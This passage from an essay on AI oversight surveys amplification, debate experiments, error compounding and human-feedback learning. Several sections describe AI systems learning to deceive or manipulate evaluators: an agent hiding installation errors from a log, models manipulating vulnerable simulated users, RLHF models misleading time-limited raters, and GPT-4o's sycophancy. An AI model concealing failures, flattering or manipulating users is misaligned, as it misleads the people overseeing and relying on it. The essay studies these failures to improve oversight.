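where the sum covers all the questions *Q<sub>i</sub>* that lead to *Q*′. For example, someone might ask when an event happened while working out whether it caused the Great Depression, or while working out whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. With 16 sub-questions per question, *Q*′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question has at most 1/32 of the total probability in the sum. Someone who sees only the sub-question must therefore have little chance of guessing the original. In Christiano's terms, each split has to throw away about 5 bits of information. He is sure that this definition of complexity isn't the right one and expects that a better one exists.

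The defence therefore works partly by limiting what each overseer sees. A fragment is safe to show an overseer because it reveals little about the whole, but this also means she can't use the whole to interpret the fragment. The scheme depends on the overseers as a group recovering the information that each one lacks.

Christiano bases his figure of 10⁸ on a search he thinks a small team could do. Ten people each generating a question every 30 seconds would produce about 2 million in a working year. He suspects that with a little deliberate effort they would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling, so their year's work would be equivalent to between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. He would be surprised if a search equivalent to 100 million random questions turned up an attack on a careful overseer who had been briefed on the dangers. He is predicting the result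 of such a search rather than reporting one, and he says he doesn't know where between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ attacks would begin to appear.

### Knowledge that does not come in pieces

Wei Dai, who discussed the plan with Christiano at length, gave translation as an example of something people can't break down. A person who has learned French by reading and listening can translate a sentence but can't write out how she does it as steps. This tacit knowledge is useless if nobody is allowed to read the whole sentence.

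Christiano accepts the example and would break the task down anyway. He expects that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds the system might know no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the resulting overseer "impoverished". He cares whether enough copies of her could still reason their way to any level of ability using outside information, possibly including advice from human translators. But outside advice could also carry an attack, so the group would have to weigh its usefulness against the risk. Christiano claims only that this approach might separate that problem from the problem of training the system.

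Saunders concludes that low-bandwidth amplification no longer teaches a machine to reason as people do. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the machine would learn from that. This removes one of the main reasons for optimism about amplification, which was that a system built from ordinary human judgement would share people's common sense about one another.

The loss could be especially bad for value learning. Suppose an overseer has to decide whether a letter of condolence is kind. If she read the whole letter, she might see at once that it is cold, even though every phrase is polite. If she saw only ten words at a time, she could approve every phrase and never notice the coldness. This loss is greater than the one that comparisons and scores cause. A rater who gives the letter 2 out of 5 has used her tacit knowledge to judge it, even though most of that knowledge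 is lost in the score, while a low-bandwidth overseer never gets to form the judgement.

In a reply that Saunders quotes, Christiano answers the general objection by describing a game he had played three times. Two debaters can see an image, and each tries to convince a judge about what it contains. One might claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed. If the other disputes this, the first supports the claim with a simpler one, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees where the ear borders the background. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thinks that the honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels up to "cat".

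The game does suggest that an overseer's narrow view need not limit what the group can find out. It is weaker evidence that the group can do without tacit knowledge, because the debaters saw the whole image and used their own eyesight to decide which ear to argue about. If nobody in the group could see the image, they would have to find the useful claims another way, such as by a very long search. The game also ends in a pixel, which is either dark or light, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a cold letter.

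Intuition isn't always better than explicit reasoning, though. Someone who does long division on paper loses nothing by not guessing, and other people can inspect and predict explicit steps more easily. The dispute is about how many of the tasks people care about resemble long division and how many resemble translation, which depends more on intuition. If enough resemble translation, a low-bandwidth system would be less capable than its rivals, and developers would have a reason not to use it. Some researchers who are otherwise sympathetic to amplification expect this, and would rather let the overseer read freely and filter out dangerous inputs.

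### A sensible division that goes wrong

Even when tacit knowledge isn't an issue, low-bandwidth overseers can take harmless-looking steps that produce a system that resists correction. Christiano and Saunders both illustrate this with an overseer who is asked what an assistant should do for its user. The overseer might split the question, as most people would, into "What does the user want?" and "What behaviour is best according to those values?" But the first answer can only approximate the user's values, and the second is whatever behaviour scores best on that approximation. That behaviour need not include checking with the user or leaving her able to stop the assistant.

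A better second question would be what to do given that this is only a best guess about what the user wants, because the answer could then be to ask her. An overseer has to know in advance that the two wordings differ, so Christiano concedes that the job requires more than "being sensible". He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage it today, but he expects it to go well mainly because he expects researchers to understand the problem better by then.

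This fits van Merwijk's prediction that habits from ordinary life will mislead people who use unnatural schemes. The fault is in how the overseers divided the question, so nobody could detect it by checking their answers one at a time.

Saunders became more nervous about amplification but still recommends work on the high-bandwidth version. If people who can read freely can't solve hard problems by dividing them up, people limited to ten words each can't either. In its Factored Cognition project, the research organisation Ought set out to investigate whether people who can read freely can do this, by having teams break questions down and reassemble the answers.

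### Testing people as judges

A debate judge may read whole transcripts, but she depends on the debaters to show her what matters. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, use a debate about where to go on holiday to explain why this might be enough. One AI system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, Bali wins. The judge hasn't considered jet lag, cost or the weather, but if any of those points would have won the debate for the first system, and it is good at debating, it would have raised that point instead. One short debate can therefore be evidence about all the debates that the two systems might have had.

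The argument for debate holds only if the judge rewards the better point. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify the judge's existing strengths and flaws. A biased judge who corrects herself when someone points out the bias could reach better verdicts than she would alone, but one who welcomes arguments that confirm her prejudices would train the systems to supply more of them. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold, though they call this "only intuition" and say nobody knows whether people are above it. The threshold might differ from question to question.

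They propose to find out by experiment, with people playing both the debaters and the judge, because AI systems at the time could not hold a real debate in ordinary language. The experimenters have to know the right answer, the wrong answer has to be plausible, the debaters must know more than the judge, and the judge must be able to check something. A debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be uninformative, because the judge could check nothing. The debaters also need practice, because honesty might win among beginners but lose to experienced liars.

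In one of two kinds of debate that Irving and Askell tried informally, two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and one pixel revealed by each. The honest player usually won. However, a judge could have ruined the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since human liars struggle to invent details quickly. An AI system might not, so a judge who learned to spot liars by their hesitation might not catch a lying AI that way.

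In the second, experts debated theoretical computer science in front of a layperson. In one debate about whether two classes of problems called P and BPP are probably equal, the layperson misunderstood the question and decided that the liar was honest. The honest debater didn't know she had misunderstood, so never corrected her. Irving and Askell fixed the problem in a second debate by letting a judge ask questions throughout. When the judge only delivers a verdict, debaters don't get the signal of confusion that a teacher gets from a pupil's puzzled look.

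Later experiments with human judges were larger and had mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not improve the accuracy of judges who hadn't read the text, but short extracts from the text did. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) let human debaters argue back and forth and reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when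 they had neither the text nor a debate.

| Study | What the judges had | Judges' accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | One written argument for each answer | No improvement | No arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | A debate between two people, with quotations | 84% | 74% with a single expert |
| Khan and colleagues | A debate between two language models | 88% | 60% with no help |

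The two positive results shouldn't be ranked against each other, because their baselines differ. In the later study, debate cut the share of wrong verdicts from 40 per cent to 12. But all three studies used questions about stories or articles, where a debater with the right answer could usually point to a passage in the text. They tested whether people can judge without reading everything, but not whether people can judge a dispute about what is kind or fair, where there may be nothing to quote.

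Irving and Askell suggest a way to get closer to values, based on a hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 CVs to employers and found that changing only the name, from one that sounded white to one that sounded African American, significantly changed the chance of a reply. Judges could hear a debate about the same CVs, and an argument that rested on the applicant's name might lose because it looked plainly racist. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter, so researchers could still measure whether debate reduced the bias.

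### How small errors add up

An accuracy of 88 per cent might be acceptable for one question. But if a conclusion depended on ten such verdicts, and the judges' mistakes were independent, all ten would be right only about 28 per cent of the time. This is a constant problem for amplification, which builds its answers out of many smaller ones.

If each of *n* sub-answers is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

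$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 100 sub-answers are each wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 39 per cent. With 1,000 sub-answers, it is over 99 per cent. To keep the chance below 1 per cent across 100 sub-answers, each could be wrong only about once in 10,000 times. The final answer may still be right, since some errors won't affect it and a careful overseer may notice others. But when every step in a chain of reasoning is necessary, one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

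Debate is supposed to save the judge from checking every step of an argument, because the opponent can point to the faulty one. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a way this can fail, in which a dishonest debater presents a long argument whose flaw neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which of 100 steps is wrong. A judge who examines one step will then probably find nothing wrong with it.

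For independent errors there is a cheap remedy, which is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Suppose three people answer each sub-question, with two possible answers and the same 0.5 per cent error rate. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.000075$$

Tripling the work cuts the chance of any error among 100 sub-answers from 39 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Christiano uses the same reasoning to dismiss concerns about an occasional urge to see the world destroyed.

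### Errors that people share

A systematic error is one that different people tend to make on the same question, because they share a bias, misread the instructions in the same way or find the same bad argument convincing. Asking several people the same question removes only the errors they don't share. Suppose everybody gets the same 0.25 per cent of sub-questions wrong, and each person makes independent mistakes on 0.25 per cent of the rest. Each person is still wrong about 0.5 per cent of the time, so a test of individual accuracy would give the same result as before.

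| Errors in each person's answers | Chance of any error in 100 sub-answers, one person each | With a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 39% | 0.7% |
| Half independent, half shared by everyone | 39% | 22% |

Asking a thousand people instead of three would leave the last figure at about 22 per cent.

A majority vote can also be less reliable than a single judge, if each judge is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A majority of 101 independent judges will be right about 84 per cent of the time if each has a 55 per cent chance of getting the question right, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each has a 45 per cent chance. Irving and Askell draw this consequence from Condorcet's jury theorem, and note that people who discuss an answer together might do better than people who only vote.

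The calculations so far assume that sub-questions arrive without regard to people's weaknesses, but training changes this. A debater rewarded for winning can learn which arguments reliably fool people and will then use them more often, though it can't exploit a judge's random slips because it can't predict them. An error that affects one question in 400 at the start of training could affect far more by the end. Christiano's attacks are an extreme case, in which a single message reliably corrupts everyone who reads it. The risk seems lower when an amplified system learns by imitating its overseers' answers, since it then has less incentive to search for whatever persuades them.

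Using different kinds of judges may help even when adding more of the same kind doesn't. Irving and Askell take some hope from Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, which found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the improvement was still measurable one to two years later. If some people are similarly good at judging arguments, developers could look for such judges or train them. But they would need a way to recognise good judges, and Irving and Askell warn that any selection method could introduce its own bias.

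For hard cases, Irving and Askell also rely on a system being able to wait, gather more evidence or hand the decision back when it detects that a question depends on a disagreement between people. They believe that doing nothing is usually safe. This fallback works for questions that divide people, but when people share an error, they agree with one another and the system has no reason to wait.

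## Is natural feedback any safer, and can algorithms learn from it?

People make mistakes when a scheme requires them to do something unfamiliar, but this is a reason to prefer familiar feedback only if familiar feedback works better. Commenters on van Merwijk's post doubted that it does.

### Objections to copying human upbringing

One reader objected that there is no safe natural intelligence to copy. People vary enormously, many are terrifying, and the reader would trust none of them with the powers that AI may bring. The reader concluded that the ways people train one another must be inadequate and that designers should want something different. Van Merwijk agreed about people but didn't think this made unnatural feedback any more attractive, since the only information about what is good still seems to be in people's brains.

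I think both are right, because they defend different claims. The existence of bad people shows that ordinary upbringing isn't enough to produce good values, but it doesn't show that some other format conveys values better. The objection does expose a gap in van Merwijk's scenario of household robots that learn from their owners' annoyance. Someone who scolds a robot for clearing her plate too early teaches it when to clear plates. She has no occasion to react to a robot that controls a bank or an army, and if she ever did, it might be too late to correct it. Feedback about great power would have to come from imagined cases, which are among the less natural formats.

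Another reader suspected that genes fix important parts of people's values, and that children learn culture mostly from other children. Van Merwijk replied that children learn from earlier generations that theft and racism are bad, and that it matters little whether parents or other adults teach them. The reader answered that as a child they had downloaded music illegally through Napster, a file-sharing service. The reader's parents considered this theft, so the reader did it without telling them. If peers matter this much, a machine that receives only a parent's corrections hasn't had a human upbringing. The story also shows that a child can understand natural feedback and learn from it to hide a behavior rather than stop it.

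Van Merwijk conceded more about genes, writing that perhaps the main reason the post might not matter is that AI systems will have very different inductive biases from people, so they will tend to draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The reader thought a difference in motives would matter more. Some psychopaths understand the norms they grew up with and can imitate them, but don't want to follow them. A learner that does want to follow a culture's norms can learn them in many ways. For example, people can learn Bedouin culture by growing up in it, by moving there as adults or, to a lesser extent, by reading and watching videos.

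Van Merwijk replied that if a machine already wants to follow human norms, the value learning problem is solved and the format no longer matters. The reader distinguished wanting to follow London's norms, whatever they are, from wanting to follow 500 particular rules that happen to be those norms. A machine with the first motive could work out the rules itself, so designers who knew how to create that motive could avoid much of value learning.

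This objection seems to me the strongest of the three, but designers still need some way to create the motive, and if they use human feedback to do it, the format of that feedback still matters. Van Merwijk was open to the possibility that the distinction between natural and unnatural feedback doesn't matter at all.

### Approval from ordinary users

Developers have already trained AI systems on something close to customers' everyday reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that many people used through ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable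 answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Clicking a button is also only partly natural feedback, since people don't normally correct each other that way. Still, the users were reacting to answers they had asked for, without a rulebook or a quota, and their approval seems to have made the model worse. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, whose role was less natural than the users', had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated evaluations and a trial with users looked good.

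But hired raters can reward flattery too, so the feedback format alone doesn't explain it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found flattery in five AI assistants. In a dataset of human comparisons, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one.

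In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rated manipulative responses highly. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of the conversations could easily miss the manipulation. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real ones, but their feedback was of the most natural kind, because they approved of what pleased them.

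### When the evaluator can't see everything

A person can also give sincere, well-judged feedback and still reward the wrong behaviour because she didn't see what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from such a person. In their main example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers on a user's computer and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card for general computation. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can add a suffix to its command that discards any error message, so a failed installation leaves no trace. A successful installation appears in the log with or without the suffix.

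The drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator and CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further *r*. If the log mentions only the drivers, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. She gives probability *p* to a hidden failure. The table uses the values from one of the experiments, where *r* is 1 and *p* is 0.5.

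| What happened | What the log shows | Real value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | One success | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1, because she thinks the two explanations are equally likely. Suppose half of all attempts succeed. An agent that shows its errors earns 3.5 on average and appears to earn the same. An agent that hides them earns 3 on average but appears to earn 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide its errors.

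In general, hiding looks better than showing an error whenever

$$1 - p(5 + r) > -4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With *r* at 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83 per cent sure of a cover-up for her feedback to discourage it. If she hated concealment enough to set *r* at 20, she would only have to be just over 20 per cent sure.

But more suspicion isn't always better. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and that she is 90 per cent sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. But she values the resulting log at −4.4, while attempting to install CUDA with error messages visible averages −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because if it stopped after the drivers, she would suspect it of hiding a failure.

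Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best possible agent would, and looks better as a result. In overjustification, the agent makes her underestimate its work less than the best possible agent would, but does worse work. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, gives Filan an example of each from his childhood. A child told to clean the house might sweep dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see him working.

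*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if RLHF in the paper's model prefers an agent that isn't really the best to one that is, the preferred agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes unlimited data and an evaluator who always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. Emmons told Filan that the definition of deceptive inflation deliberately ignores what the agent is thinking, since trial and error can produce the same behaviour without any intent to deceive.

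The evaluator in this model also never learns what kind of agent she is evaluating. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear. A real evaluator might realize what the agent was doing after a few broken installations, but perhaps not before it had learned the trick. Ordinary praise would be no better here than the comparisons the model uses, because the problem comes from what she can see.

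Real evaluators make similar mistakes when they can see everything but don't have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people limited time to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. RLHF made the models better at convincing these people that the models' answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

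### Working out what the evaluator believed

Given information about the evaluator's beliefs, an algorithm could apply her feedback to the behaviour she thought she saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video were sometimes fooled into praising the hand when it was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for their mistaken belief could infer that they liked grasping, and reward the hand for that instead.

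Lang and colleagues tested this idea on four versions of their software examples, using a simulated evaluator and giving the algorithm an exact model of her beliefs. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The version that took account of her beliefs found the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case shown in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so her feedback reveals only the average value of the two ways of succeeding. That feedback is consistent with her placing a very high value on successes with the errors suppressed, and an agent optimising for that value would keep suppressing them.

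Lang and Forré make the idea more realistic by assuming that people think about features of behaviour, such as whether a program is valid, and not about every step of it. They write λ for the features that a piece of behaviour ξ really has, ε for the features the evaluator believes she sees in an observation *o*, and *R* for how much she values each feature:

$$\text{real value} = \langle \lambda(\xi), R \rangle, \qquad \text{her rating} = \langle \varepsilon(o), R \rangle$$

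The brackets mean multiplying each feature's strength by its value and adding up the results. The algorithm works out *R* from the ratings and the beliefs, then applies *R* to the real features.

In one of their examples, people rate computer code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose, to add some numbers, that valid code is worth 3 to the evaluator and a vulnerability subtracts 10. She rates a valid program 3 because she misses its vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her ratings don't show how much she dislikes them, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings just as well. But if she spots one in another valid program and rates that program −7, the algorithm can infer that a vulnerability subtracts 10 and correct her first rating from 3 to −7, even though she never found out about her mistake.

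They prove that this works whenever the real features of every possible piece of behaviour are a weighted sum of features the evaluator believes she has seen. In practice, she has to notice each kind of flaw sometimes, which is a much weaker requirement than never being fooled. But the algorithm has to know her beliefs, including which program fooled her.

Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from large AI models. A capable model's internal representation of the code would stand in for the real features. The same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it, would stand in for the evaluator's beliefs. The proposal depends on this second stand-in having the same blind spots as the evaluator. They acknowledge that a model that talks like a particular person may not represent the world internally as that person does, and call this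 the most speculative part of the proposal. They report no experiments.

### Algorithms that allow for how people teach

Other methods concentrate on the habits people show when they praise, punish or stay silent. One of these, policy shaping, treats praise as evidence that an action was right, and assumes that each comment is correct with a fixed probability *C*. If an action has received Δ more positive comments than negative ones, the probability that it is good is

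$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* at 0.7, one positive comment gives a probability of 0.7 and two give about 0.84. The learner multiplies this by the probability that it would choose the action from experience alone, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that from experience alone it would go right 60 per cent of the time and left 40 per cent, but people have praised left twice and never commented on right. The learner would then go left about 53 per cent of the time.

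Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. They had 26 volunteers watch recordings of the video game Pac-Man and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They compared the volunteers with a simulated teacher that marked any departure from one winning strategy as bad. The table gives the average score over 1,000 games of learning.

| Source of comments | First board | Second board |
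|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence would mean "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, probably because they could recognise several good ways to play. This is some evidence for van Merwijk's view that familiar feedback carries knowledge that a stricter format would lose. The effect of the instructions is less certain, because each volunteer worked under the special instructions only after the open-ended ones, and the reported margins of error treat repeated learning runs with the same person's comments as separate samples.

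Policy shaping assumes that mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Five mistaken comments in favour of the same action would make the learner about 99 per cent sure that it was good. In Pac-Man, the game's score eventually corrects such errors, but a system learning what people value has no separate score to correct them.

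The volunteers were silent about 30 per cent of the time. The learner did better when it counted silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told that silence would mean disapproval. However, the recorded play was much better than random, so treating every action in it as approved would also have helped.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that silence often meant disapproval when people trained a virtual dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. About 55 per cent of the trainers they classified usually rewarded correct actions and said nothing about incorrect ones, while 41 per cent usually responded to both. Only six people usually punished incorrect actions and said nothing about correct ones.

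Their algorithm interprets silence according to the trainer's habits. Suppose a dog trainer misjudges one action in ten, and stays silent after 10 per cent of the actions she thinks are right and 90 per cent of those she thinks are wrong. She will be silent after 18 per cent of correct actions and 82 per cent of incorrect ones. If the dog was equally likely to be right or wrong, her silence makes it 82 per cent likely that it was wrong. If she had the opposite habits, her silence would make it 82 per cent likely that the dog was right.

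In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions with a version that made fixed assumptions about silence, compared with 17 and 19 per cent with two algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward. In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, a version that inferred each trainer's habits succeeded in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the version with fixed assumptions. Adapting to the trainer evidently helped, but the dog still failed to learn the whole task in half the sessions. Both versions assume that a trainer's habits stay the same throughout, although people may give less feedback as a learner improves.

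COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues proposed in 2017, allows for one such change by treating feedback as an advantage. After each piece of feedback *f*, it adjusts the learner's settings θ:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here π is the probability of the action that the learner took, and α controls the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more likely in that situation, criticism makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. So the learner doesn't forget a mastered skill when the trainer stops praising it. The learner also has no reason to repeat a cycle of actions to collect praise, because it never adds the praise up.

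MacGlashan and colleagues proved that COACH settles on behaviour that no small change would improve, provided that feedback measures advantage. They also used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot. People's feedback doesn't fit that assumption exactly, but some departures are harmless. Punishing the "alright" dog for its usual detour, for example, would have pushed it towards the shorter route that participants wanted. But praising a failed attempt out of kindness would encourage the learner to repeat it.

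### Learning to interpret feedback

An algorithm could avoid such assumptions by learning how each person gives feedback. But Leike and colleagues pointed out that this is circular, because learning to interpret feedback requires feedback that the algorithm already understands. Suppose someone praises a robot that has just dropped a cup. She may like broken cups, or she may be encouraging the robot, and more praise of the same kind won't show which. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that an algorithm can't learn both a person's values and how she acts on them without further assumptions.

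Loftin and colleagues' algorithm avoids this circularity by assuming that the reward key means approval and that people press the wrong key at a known rate. Once the dog has learned from the keys which way to run in one situation, it can check when the trainer stayed silent there and use that to interpret her silence in other situations. If she used the reward key for encouragement rather than approval, everything the algorithm inferred from that key could be wrong.

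Language models offer a broader starting point because they have already learned from text how people express approval and annoyance. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues trained models on real conversations between users and chatbots. When a user's next message showed dissatisfaction, one method had a model rewrite the earlier answer to address the complaint, then trained the chatbot to prefer the rewritten version. Another used a user's past conversations to predict which answers they would prefer. Both methods made the models better at following instructions and adapting to individual users.

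Of these methods, this one comes closest to natural feedback. The user doesn't have to score anything, and a message such as "shorter, and leave out the jargon" contains information that a thumbs-down can't. But Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had mixed results with a similar approach in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training on what users had said, and not only on whether they were satisfied, helped with short questions written for a test but not with longer, more complex ones.

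These methods assume that a model can infer what a user meant and that the user judged the answer correctly. Someone who asks whether a lump is harmless may thank the chatbot for a reassuring answer. Even if the model interprets her thanks perfectly, it learns only that she was satisfied, not whether the lump was harmless.

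## How can the risk of overseer error be measured in advance?

To measure overseer error before training a system, designers need either test cases with known answers or a way to estimate the error rate without them. For example, if a patient thanks a chatbot for its advice about a lump, nobody can tell whether that feedback was mistaken without knowing what the lump was.

### Listing what the scheme asks for

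The easiest method needs no participants. The designers list each thing the overseer has to do and mark the steps where people would ordinarily do something else. For example, an owner who scores her cleaning robot from 1 to 5 has to look at every room, compare the result with a fixed standard, and pick one number. She would look at the rooms anyway, but using a fixed standard means ignoring last week's job, and people usually judge a learner by its recent performance. Picking one number for a clean kitchen and a wet carpet is a different kind of problem, because the score can lose information even if she picks it correctly.

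This kind of list shows where people might go wrong, but not how often. It can also miss habits the designers don't know about, such as the one neither of Ho and colleagues' models predicted.

### Estimating error rates with HEART

Engineers in dangerous industries have long had to estimate how often an operator will make a mistake, using methods known as human reliability analysis. There are many such methods, some made for a single industry, according to *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report commissioned by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE. One of the simplest is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams proposed in 1985.

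An analyst using HEART first chooses the closest match from nine general types of task, each with a basic error rate *P*₀. She then looks through 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a multiplier *m*, which is the most it is expected to raise the error rate. Finally, she judges what proportion *a* of that full effect applies, from 0 to 1, and calculates

$$P(\text{error}) = P_0 \prod_i \big[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\big]$$

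One condition is having to unlearn a technique and apply one that rests on an opposite philosophy, which has a multiplier of 6. This is close to what van Merwijk worries about. The basic rate for a routine, well-practised, rapid task that needs little skill is 0.02. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, suggest this rate for checking that a power line is dead. Suppose an analyst puts the rating of short clips in the same category and judges that the unlearning condition half applies. The estimated error rate is then

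$$0.02 \times (5 \times 0.5 + 1) = 0.07$$

so the rater would make 7 mistakes in 100 clips instead of 2.

The table gives some of HEART's other multipliers. The examples in the last column are illustrations and not part of the method.

| Condition | Largest multiplier | How an overseer might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time to notice and correct errors | 11 | Rating answers to a quota |
| The operator and the designer picture the system differently | 8 | Using a reward to mean "use this next" |
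| Unlearning a technique and applying an opposite one | 6 | Scoring without encouraging |
| Ambiguous standards | 5 | Judging "helpfulness" with no definition |
| Little or no independent checking | 3 | Being the only rater for each answer |
| An incentive to use a more dangerous procedure | 2 | Earning a fixed fee per example |
| Absolute judgements beyond the person's ability or experience | 1.6 | Giving marks out of 100 on an unfamiliar subject |

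If these multipliers carried over to AI feedback, a severe shortage of time would increase errors more than having to unlearn a habit. Once raters were used to the format, giving them more time might therefore prevent more errors than making the format more natural. For new raters, unfamiliarity could matter more, since HEART's largest multiplier, 17, is for potentially important situations that are new or rare.

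However, there are good reasons not to trust HEART's estimates that far. If one analyst judges the proportions to be 0.5 for unlearning, 0.2 for ambiguous standards and 0.1 for time pressure, HEART gives an error rate of 25 per cent. A colleague who chose 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 for the same job would get 8 per cent. HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre, calls HEART very subjective and says that analysts have little guidance on choosing the proportions and vary considerably in how they do it. The method also ignores interactions between conditions, so an analyst could count the same problem twice if raters find a standard ambiguous because they have no time to read it. HFIDTC's own copy of the HEART tables wrongly gives the routine, rapid task a basic error rate of 0.09 instead of 0.02, which would raise the estimate of 7 per cent to almost 32.

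Kirwan and colleagues tested HEART and two other methods by asking 30 analysts to estimate error rates that the researchers already knew. The estimates of 23 analysts correlated significantly with the true rates. *Estimating the impact of label design*, which applies HEART to medication errors, reports that the average precision across the three methods was 72 per cent. But an estimate counted as precise if it was within a factor of ten of the true rate, so an estimate of 0.07 would be precise if the true rate were anywhere from 0.007 to 0.7. Estimates this rough are useful for finding the worst steps in a procedure, but not for deciding whether an overseer is reliable enough.

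Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the multipliers against later research. They assessed about 25,000 papers, found 180 that met their standards, and kept 32 of the 38 conditions unchanged, including the one for unlearning. They kept a multiplier if new evidence supported it or if nothing new contradicted it, so an unchanged multiplier may not have been confirmed. Williams invented HEART, and his company helped fund the work.

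Nobody appears to have validated HEART for AI feedback. Bell and Williams say it applies to any industry where human reliability matters, while HFIDTC thinks it would need considerable development for use in other domains. French et al. (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis*, add that no method yet combines what researchers know about individuals, teams and organisations. A more basic difficulty is that errors in AI feedback can be hard to define. An operator who closes the wrong valve has clearly made an error, but there may be no agreed right answer when a rater judges whether a letter of condolence is kind.

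### Pilots with known answers

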